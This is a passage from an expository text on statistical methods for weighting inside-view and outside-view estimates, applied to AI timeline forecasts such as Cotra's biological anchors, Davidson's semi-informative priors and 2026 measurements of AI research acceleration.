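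If the typical errors are 1 and 3 and the correlation is 0.8, the better estimate gets a weight of 6.6/5.2, or about 1.27, and the worse one gets −0.27. The negative weight makes sense because the worse estimate usually errs in the same direction as the better one and by more. If the better estimate is 10 and the worse one is 13, the most likely explanation is that something pushed both up and pushed the worse one further, so the truth is probably below 10. The formula gives 9.2.

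The weight on the worse estimate is negative when ρ is greater than the smaller error divided by the larger one, which is 1/3 here. When ρ is below 1/3, the worse estimate pulls the answer towards itself, and when ρ is exactly 1/3, the forecaster should ignore it.

Using a negative weight requires a good estimate of the correlation. In this example, the negative weight lowers the typical error from 1 to 0.79 if the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.3, the same weights raise the typical error to 1.28. Boor suggests giving an estimate no credibility when the formula gives it a negative weight, and full credibility when its weight is above one. This rule is sensible for AI forecasts because nobody has measured the correlation.

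Inside and outside views of AI can easily share errors, especially when the same person builds the argument and chooses the reference class. The errors were independent in the example with five classes. If their correlation were 0.5 instead, the weight on an inside-view estimate of 20% would fall from 0.38 to 0.28, and the combined estimate would fall from 3.1% to 2.2%. This correlation reduces the weight on whichever view has the larger error, which here is the inside view.

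Inside-view arguments can also share errors. Suppose five writers each make an argument with an error variance of 1, and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6. The average of the five arguments has an error variance of (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.68, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. Adding more writers cannot bring the variance below 0.6, so even a thousand such arguments would carry less information than two independent ones. In the five-class example, the five correlated arguments would together get a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.76 for five independent ones.

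### Should rough estimates shrink?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for shrinking speculative estimates in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was replying to people who chose charities by roughly calculating how much good each dollar would do. Some of them argued that preventing human extinction was so valuable that almost any chance of success made it the best cause.

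Karnofsky started from BeerAdvocate, a website that rated beers by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the site's average score of 3.66, to the real ones. A beer with ten five-star reviews got 4.33. This is the credibility formula with K = 10. The site gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a higher number and that its rankings had changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

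A charity estimate has no review count, so Karnofsky based its weight on the variance of its error. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that one action has a value of X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + X²), so the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Above 1, larger estimates should therefore influence a decision less. This result depends on the error growing in proportion to the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the adjusted value would always be half the estimate.

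Karnofsky didn't recommend putting numbers into the formula to evaluate real charities. A prior needs a reference class, and he couldn't say whether a deworming charity belonged with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. He thought his intuition drew on more information than any formula he could write down, though he admitted that trusting it could become an excuse for believing what he wanted.

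The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that rough estimates should move towards an average. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But Ord argued that a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was the wrong shape of prior for the most extreme cases. A bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply by the blogger steven0461, calculates that Karnofsky's prior treats a value ten standard deviations from the mean as about 10²² times less likely than an average one. On this account, the prior ruled out very effective charities before anyone looked at the evidence. Someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can reasonably expect the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but not with million-to-one confidence.

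The reply also gives an example in which the prior is not a bell curve. A charity is almost equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 per dollar, and has one chance in 10,000 of being worth 100. An analysis then gives an estimate of 100, a result that is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as otherwise. The chance of the high value rises to only about 4 in 10,000, so the charity's expected value rises from 0.51 to about 0.54. Rough evidence for an extraordinary claim can therefore have little effect even under a much less extreme prior. But a few more independent results like this would make the high value the main reason to donate, whereas Karnofsky's prior would require far stronger evidence.

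Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replied that his conclusion didn't depend on assuming a bell curve. Combining a very vague estimate with even a modestly informative prior gives a result close to the prior, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. He now treated the outside view as just one of several models, each with its own uncertainty. He later added that his simple weights assumed these uncertainties were uncorrelated.

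Karnofsky also corrected a common reading of his argument. He wanted to adjust estimates of how good an action is, and did not advocate adjusting the probability of an event in the same way. He considered reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause. Someone who cites him to lower a 20% estimate of AI catastrophe to 2% is therefore using the argument in a way he excluded. A forecaster can still shrink a probability, as the five-class example does, but doing so requires comparable classes with known rates and an estimate of the inside view's error.

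### When causes make the class irrelevant

Yudkowsky argued that a detailed understanding of causes can make the reference class redundant. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, the character Phaecrinon points out that very few possible arrangements of metal and fuel make a spacecraft that can land on the Moon. The engineers who first built one had no earlier landings to count, so they must have worked out from its parts that it could succeed. The other character, Plato, answers that people trust such calculations because engineers' calculations have succeeded many times before.

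Both are partly right. Statisticians say that causes *screen off* a class when the class adds no information once the causes are known:

P(outcome | causes and class) = P(outcome | causes)

Once someone has accurately measured the woman in New York City with a tape measure, the average height for the city is irrelevant. In the credibility formula, *v* is close to zero and Z is close to 1, because the measurement leaves almost nothing unknown and people know from experience that tape measures are accurate. For a causal account of a new technology to make the base rate irrelevant in the same way, it would have to include every cause that matters, with accurate values for each, and its author would need good evidence of having understood how the causes interact.

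The textbook team also had a causal account, but it left out the kinds of mishap that had delayed earlier teams. Unlike that team, Plato's engineers have tested their parts separately, and their predictions for whole machines have usually come true.

AI is closer to the textbook than to the spacecraft in this respect, but causal reasoning can still show that a past pattern is likely to fail. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), for example, Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001 about a graph that showed computing power growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky thought that the pace depended on the engineers, so much faster engineers should produce faster growth. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the engineering problems might get harder at the same rate as the engineers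 got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He compared the mistake to one identified by the economist Robert Lucas, that of assuming a statistical pattern will survive a change in the conditions that produced it.

This argument is a good reason to distrust the old trend as a reference class, but it doesn't provide an accurate new forecast. Faster engineers make faster growth more likely. How much faster is still unknown, and other limits, such as the time needed to build factories, could hold growth back.

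In the five-class example, allowing the new technology to differ from the five classes by a further factor of ten raises Z from 0.38 to 0.62, but it also raises the typical error of the combined estimate from a factor of about 4.2 to about 6.1. The forecaster should therefore give the inside view more weight but be less confident in the combined estimate. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Phaecrinon similarly says that for a new and poorly understood process, perhaps neither view works, and that even a tentative conclusion requires extremely lopsided evidence.

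A forecaster can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the technology. *The Outside View Isn't Magic* distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete model from those caused by human bias. People usually fix an incomplete model as they gain experience, but their biases tend to remain. A forecaster with a complete list of the causes at work in AI could therefore ignore other technologies, but their own past errors would still be relevant. In the discussion under *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson suggested a related check on Yudkowsky's central concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", by asking what details they leave out and how well earlier forecasts that relied on them had turned out.

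## When the two views contradict each other

Suppose an outside view puts an AI milestone at 2070 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and an inside view puts it at 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years. A forecaster can give both views some weight in two ways, which lead to very different forecasts.

Credibility theory *blends* estimates by treating them as noisy measurements of one quantity and producing a single estimate between them. In a *mixture*, the forecaster treats the views as rival models, gives each a probability of being right, and keeps both forecasts. People call both operations weighting, but a weight of 0.5 in a blend puts the estimate halfway between the two views, while in a mixture it gives each model a 50% chance of being right.

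### One example, two answers

If both views follow normal distributions and their errors are independent, the credibility formula gives the inside view a weight of 225/(225 + 9), or about 0.96. The combined estimate is about 2031.5. Its variance is 9 × 225/(9 + 225), or about 8.7, so its standard deviation is 2.9 years. The combined forecast is slightly narrower than the inside view alone, even though the other view's estimate is 40 years later.

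An equal mixture has a mean of 2050. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus the squared distance from each view to the mean:

(9 + 225)/2 + 20² = 517

The standard deviation is about 23 years, and most of the variance comes from the disagreement between the two views. The mean describes this forecast badly because the distribution has a tall, narrow peak at 2030 and a low, wide one at 2070, with only a 12% chance that the milestone arrives between 2040 and 2060.

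The mixture and the blend also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the milestone has not been reached by 2040. The probability of this was about 0.04% under the inside view and 98% under the outside view. Bayes' theorem therefore reduces the inside view's weight in the mixture from 50% to about 0.04%, and the mixture's expected date moves to about 2071. Someone who had relied on the blend would still expect the milestone within about a year.

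Blending two estimates works well when both are nearly right and their errors partly cancel, as when two surveyors measure the same field with imperfect tapes. It is much less suitable when the estimates rest on conflicting accounts of how the world works. If one forecaster expects AI to speed up its own development and another expects progress to continue at its historical pace, a date halfway between their forecasts may be unlikely under either account.

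A blend also gives more weight to a view with a smaller stated error. The inside view gets 96% of the weight only because its stated error is small, and people's ranges tend to be too narrow. A mixture gives no extra weight in advance to a view with a narrow range.

### Why the normal model becomes more certain

A normal density for the date *t* is proportional to the exponential of −(*t* − mean)²/(2 × variance). Bayes' theorem combines two independent sources by multiplying their densities, which adds the exponents:

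−(*t* − 2030)²/18 − (*t* − 2070)²/450

The width of the combined distribution depends only on the coefficient of *t*² in this expression, −(1/18 + 1/450). The dates 2030 and 2070 affect only where the distribution is centered, so its standard deviation would be 2.9 years whether the two dates were identical or 400 years apart.

A forecaster can check for a conflict before combining the two views. If both stated errors are right and neither view is biased, the difference between the two dates should have a standard deviation of √234, or about 15 years. A difference of 40 years or more then has less than a 1% chance. A difference that large is therefore evidence that one view is biased or that somebody has understated an error, which the normal formula does not account for.

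One fix is to increase both standard deviations by the same factor until the difference is no longer surprising. Multiplying them by 2.6 raises the combined standard deviation to 7.7 years, but the estimate stays at 2031.5 because the relative weights haven't changed.

Another fix is to change the shape of the distributions. Under the inside view's normal curve, 2070 is about 4 × 10³⁸ times less likely than 2030, and no argument about AI justifies that much confidence. A *heavy-tailed* distribution falls off more slowly. The Cauchy distribution, for example, can put half its probability between 2028 and 2032, as the inside view does, and still make 2070 only about 400 times less likely than 2030.

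If the inside view has this shape and the outside view stays normal, the combined forecast has a median of about 2037 and a 31% chance that the milestone comes after 2050. With an outside view of 2110 instead of 2070, the combined forecast would peak at about 2104, because the heavy-tailed source loses influence when the conflict is large enough. The normal model would have given about 2033. If the shapes are swapped, the Cauchy outside view loses influence to the normal inside view, and the estimate is about 2030.4.

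| Method | Median | Chance by 2040 | Chance after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, both views normal | 2031.5 | 99.8% | Almost 0 |
| Blend, heavy-tailed outside view | 2030.4 | 99.9% | Almost 0 |
| Blend, heavy-tailed inside view | 2037 | 56% | 31% |
| Equal mixture | 2037 | 51% | 45% |

*Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews the theory behind this behavior and cautions that the known results are far from covering models as complex as the ones statisticians routinely use. *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression* (Gagnon) has since studied the approach for linear regression.

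Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, who recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials, note that people may know a good deal about a prior's center and spread but very little about its tails. The tails matter most when the prior and the data conflict. In the AI example, a forecaster who gives only one view heavy tails has decided in advance to discount that view if the two conflict, and the stated means and standard deviations are no basis for that decision.

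### The chance that the argument is wrong

A mixture requires a probability that each model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to a single argument about a catastrophe. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A scientific report provides only P(X | A). Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

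Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can be fatal. An influential analysis of whether an American particle collider could destroy the Earth used about 30 steps to reach a risk estimate below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the analysis contained one.

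The safety case for that collider did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the earlier bound, which had therefore erred on the side of caution even though the argument for it was unsound.

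This is why P(X | ¬A) is so hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues call it "the most difficult component" of the equation, because an unsound argument can contain a mistake of any size. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was too low by a factor of more than a hundred, largely because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

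Correcting for possible error in the argument raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, since almost any other value is higher, and lowers an estimate close to 100%. Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true when the argument is very likely to be sound, but few people would say that of the best argument about superintelligent AI.

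Suppose an argument gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and has an even chance of being sound. The overall probability also depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. If that chance is 0.1%, the overall probability is about 10%. If it is 10%, the overall probability is 15%, and if it is 30%, the overall probability is 25%. Doubting the argument therefore doesn't show that the risk is lower than 20%.

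A base rate is the natural choice for P(X | ¬A). The rule then resembles the credibility formula, with P(A) in place of Z, but P(A) is the probability that an argument is sound, while Z depends on the sizes of two errors. How well the base rate serves here also depends on why the argument failed. The record of earlier technologies is a good guide if the argument failed because AI turned out to resemble them, but it is no better than the argument if the reason was that AI turned out to be stranger than anyone had supposed.

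Independent arguments can reduce the reliance on this number. One study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes argued that they would evaporate. It also argued that any stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep an electric charge, and that the existence of long-lived stars shows that neutral, stable ones would grow too slowly to matter. The second and third arguments each cover cases in which the previous one fails.

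A sceptic can apply the rule to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which might also be flawed. They accept this and calculate that even if their argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in their example would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Weights on six biological anchors

The most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s was Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). It estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy, and when developers could afford that much. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra used a mixture of six hypotheses based on biology. Three of them assume a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power and differ in their "horizon". *Grokking bioanchors*, by Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, explains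 that the horizon is how much data it takes to find out whether a change to the system has made it better or worse.

| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain growing to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
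| Medium horizon | Learning from hours or days at a time | 30% |
| Long horizon | Learning from months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | All the animal brains in evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The weights are probabilities that Cotra chose after discussing how plausible each hypothesis seemed, and she called such choices "dependent on intuitive priors". She based one adjustment on the evidence that no company had yet built transformative AI. Some company probably would have if a small amount of computation were enough, so she ruled out the lowest values, which removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability. Other choices were much looser. She gave a probability of about 80% that the long-horizon amount of computation or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say a third.

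The last row of the table is Cotra's allowance for being wrong about the whole framework. She had no way to estimate how much computation would be necessary in that case, so she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. In Ord and colleagues' notation, this sets P(X | ¬A) to zero for arrival by 2100. Cotra called the assumption somewhat conservative.

The forecast's median was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, considers that date no longer plausible but finds little fault with the weights. Keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would barely have changed the result. The main error was in the pace of algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to train the same system. Cotra assumed gains of about 30% a year, but they were about 200%. Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year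 instead of the 3.6-fold forecast, a gap that also reflects smaller errors.

A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Every hypothesis in the mixture relied on the same growth forecast, so spreading the weight across six hypotheses did not protect against an error in that forecast. Relying on a single growth forecast is one reason the mixture gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those that were typical by early 2026.

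Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. By March 2026 she was working at METR, which tests AI systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she called forecasts she had made that January much too conservative. She had expected the best system at the end of 2026 to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A model released in February already managed tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra gave about a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She no longer saw any solid trend that forecasters could extend to show it wouldn't happen soon.

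### Weights on whole forecasts

Epoch AI applied the same operation to whole models in a review of forecasts available in late 2022. Eight staff members judged how likely each of five timeline models was to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave 0.50 to Cotra's model, 0.28 to Tom Davidson's model based on the years of AI research without success, 0.16 to a model based on Hanson's jumps in economic growth, and 0.03 to each of the other two. The resulting mixture gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival year of 2089.

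Epoch AI's staff disagreed widely on how much weight to give Cotra's model, with individual weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. A simple calculation from the published figures puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at about 16% using the weights of the person who trusted her model least, and about 41% using those of the person who trusted it most. Epoch AI warned against reading the weights as exact probabilities and noted that the choice of averaging method mattered even more.

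The review also scaled the weights to add up to one. In a mixture, this amounts to assuming that exactly one of the five models is right. The review reserved no weight for the possibility that all five are wrong, whereas Cotra had reserved 10% for the failure of her whole framework.

Epoch AI also combined five forecasts based on judgment, including a survey of AI researchers and a forecast by Samotsvety, a team with a successful record. It weighted each source by how well calibrated it was likely to be and averaged the forecasts on the odds scale. This method pools opinions instead of assigning probabilities to rival models. Samotsvety got the largest weight, 0.40, mainly because Epoch AI's staff knew and trusted its forecasting. The combined forecast had a median of 2045, more than four decades earlier than the median from the models. Epoch AI kept the two groups separate because the judgment-based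 forecasters may already have taken the models into account, so averaging the groups could count the same evidence twice.

Unlike an actuary's weights, none of these came from measured errors. They also didn't necessarily reflect the staff's overall views, so 2089 was not Epoch AI's own forecast. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and his colleague Yafah Edelman have since argued from current trends in *AI in 2040* that the default expectation for the next 15 years "should be wild".

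Shorter timelines have also made it riskier to combine forecasts of different milestones, as the review did. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that when a forecaster expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median wait.

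## AI timelines: years without success and a changing rate of progress

Epoch AI's staff compared five timeline models in late 2022, and the runner-up uses almost no information about AI systems themselves. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort the field was putting in and that it had not yet succeeded. Success means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Because this person knows nothing about language models or benchmarks, the forecast is almost purely an outside view.

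### Sixty-four failures

Davidson treats each year of research as a *trial* with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Laplace's rule of succession is a classic way to estimate such a chance. If the sun has risen on all of N days, the rule puts the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if there had been two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson counts 64 years of failure up to 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

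Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson's replacement, which Epoch AI describes as a generalization of Laplace's rule, lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, *f*, which is the chance that the first year of research succeeds. The forecaster also chooses a start date, a definition of a trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson mostly uses a start date of 1956 and one virtual success.

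Four reference classes help to set *f*.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly informative |
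| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years. With one virtual success, the median wait is 1/*f* − 1 trials, so taking the list at face value would give *f* = 1/76. But the list contains only successes, so the cautious estimate is lower, at 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Boor's trade-off between accuracy and bias also applies here, since the class with the least noise may have the largest bias.

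Davidson combined the classes by judgment rather than by formula and chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. Davidson considers all four arguments "fairly weak", and other people could reasonably choose numbers at least three times higher or lower.

### The credibility formula inside the model

Davidson's prior is a beta distribution, the case in which the credibility formula is exact. One virtual success means that *a* = 1 and *a* + *b* = 1/*f*. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next trial is

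1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

This is a weighted average of the observed success rate, which is zero, and the base rate, *f*:

Z × 0 + (1 − Z) × *f*, where Z = *n*/(*n* + 1/*f*)

So K = 1/*f*. With *f* = 1/300 and 64 failed years, Z is 64/364, or about 0.18, and the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

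| First-trial probability | K | Z after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2 | 0.97 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 50 | 0.56 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.39 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 300 | 0.18 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.5% |

In insurance, the group average and K are separate numbers, so an actuary can believe that accidents are rare in an industry and that its firms differ enormously. In Davidson's default model, *f* sets both the base rate and the weight on it. Someone who thinks AGI is very hard starts with a low estimate and learns little from further failures, because they expected them. Davidson concludes that the failures so far are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone whose forecast is below about 5% must have started with a low *f*.

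Changing the number of virtual successes, *a*, separates the two roles, because in general K = *a*/*f*. With *a* = 1, the standard deviation of the chances of success across technologies roughly equals their mean. A smaller *a* means that the chances differ more. Davidson recommends a smaller *a* when a technology could belong to several reference classes that differ in difficulty, which is the usual reason for giving a group average less weight.

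To choose *a*, Davidson considers how far 50 failures should lower a starting chance of 1/100. The chance falls to 1/600 with *a* = 0.1, which Davidson finds much too large a change, and to 1/105 with *a* = 10, which seems much too small. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. For *f* = 1/300, varying *a* within this range changes the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%, so *f* matters far more than *a*.

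The only evidence specific to AI in this calculation is that no one has succeeded yet. A year in which researchers learned nothing and a year in which they solved half the remaining problems would both count as one failure. Davidson lists this as a weakness. In 2021, he thought it made the near-term forecasts too high because the best AI systems were then nowhere near AGI.

### Counting effort instead of years

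A calendar year is an odd unit for counting trials in a field that has grown as fast as AI. Davidson therefore also counts trials as percentage increases in the total number of years researchers have worked on AI, or in the computation used to develop the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain unusually many trials.

Suppose, for example, that each of the 16 years after 2020 contained three times as many trials as an average earlier year. With *f* = 1/300 and 64 past failures, the chance of success by the end of 2036 would be 48/(364 + 47), or about 12%, compared with 4% at the earlier rate of trials. The chance is higher only because the forecaster expects more trials, since the base rate per trial is the same.

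Davidson's own results for AGI by 2036 follow the same pattern.

| What counts as a trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. For an overall forecast, Davidson gave each definition of a trial a starting weight of 30% and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then used Bayes' theorem to adjust them for the failures so far. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

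Other forecasts have since moved much closer to the present. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites, from 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

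The review treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The methods are probably less independent than this implies, since traders and survey respondents can read the same computing models and watch the same product launches. The review also warns that forecasters lack a set of resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. The typical errors required for Boor's formula are therefore unknown for all these methods.

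The calendar-year version of Davidson's model has moved in the opposite direction. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. This is down from 4.2%, partly because less time remains. But in this model, even a decade of spectacular progress would lower the estimate for the next year if AGI had not arrived by then.

### A rate that drifts

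One possible repair is to stop assuming that the true rate is constant. In 1975, the actuaries Hans Gerber and Donald Jones described credibility formulas for a quantity that changes over time. Each year, the actuary revises the old estimate using the latest result:

new estimate = Z × (latest result) + (1 − Z) × (old estimate)

Suppose the true rate changes each year by a random amount that averages zero and has variance *u*, the *drift variance*. As before, *v* is the variance of the noise in one year's result. Let C be the expected squared error of the old estimate as a guide to this year's rate. Then

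Z = C/(C + *v*)

and next year's C is Z*v* + *u*. The first term is the error that remains after the actuary has used the latest result, and the second is the error that another year of drift adds. In the first year, C is the between-case variance, *w*, so Z is the ordinary credibility factor for one observation.

Without drift, Z shrinks every year and all the past results end up with equal weight, as in the ordinary formula. With drift, C stops shrinking once the error that each new result removes equals the error that the drift adds. Setting this year's C equal to next year's gives

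Z²/(1 − Z) = *u*/*v*

If the drift variance is 0.1 of the noise variance, Z settles at about 0.27. If the two are equal, it settles at about 0.62. Each year's result loses weight as it ages, and everything more than five years old has a combined weight of about 21% in the first case and less than 1% in the second. The original base rate also loses its weight over time, because a rate that drifts without limit may end up anywhere. If the rate tended to return to the group average, the base rate would keep some weight permanently.

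Davidson's start date is an abrupt version of the same idea, giving no weight to earlier failures and full weight to later ones. Davidson also tried a more gradual approach, which starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, and weights each year by its technological progress. With *f* = 1/300, this gives a 3.1% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 0.22% if every year counts as a full trial.

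But discounting old failures has little effect on a forecast that begins in 1956. Even giving all 64 yearly failures zero weight would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 5.1%. A record showing only that AGI did not arrive each year contains too little information for its weighting to matter much. The recursion is more useful for a quantity that researchers can measure every year, such as the rate at which AI systems improve.

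### Twice the old pace

From August to October 2026, METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had unusual access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The central measurement was 1.9 times, based on an index that combines many benchmarks.

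Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measurement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment or rely on the weaker evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

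The recursion shows roughly what the public numbers imply for older years. Suppose a forecaster tracks the logarithm of the pace and treats the range of 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval for the error in one year's measurement. After a long period at the old pace, the forecaster measures a pace 1.9 times the old one. The forecast for the next year rises to about 1.2 times the old pace if Z is 0.27, and to about 1.5 times if Z is 0.62.

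The measurement is also evidence about Z. If the errors and the drift are normally distributed, a result of 1.9 is about 3.5 times as probable when the drift and noise variances are equal as when the drift variance is 0.1 of the noise variance. That favors giving the older years less weight. With the figure of 1.4 from all companies, the ratio is only about 1.1, which is hardly evidence. Both ratios come from a single change in pace, which is little evidence of how often such changes occur, however many benchmark scores went into measuring it.

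Noise may be increasing as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faster change is a reason to give the latest year more weight, but less reliable measurement counteracts this, and Z would stay the same if both variances tripled.

### Seven times the old slope

A second measurement, from November 2026, appears to show a much larger acceleration. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026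 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

AI as a whole is not necessarily advancing seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A forecaster who followed only the loss would have missed that improvement, whatever value of Z they chose.

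The loss can also jump when broader measures don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss figures break their trend while two capability indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written-out reasoning. The loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so it wouldn't capture that difference.

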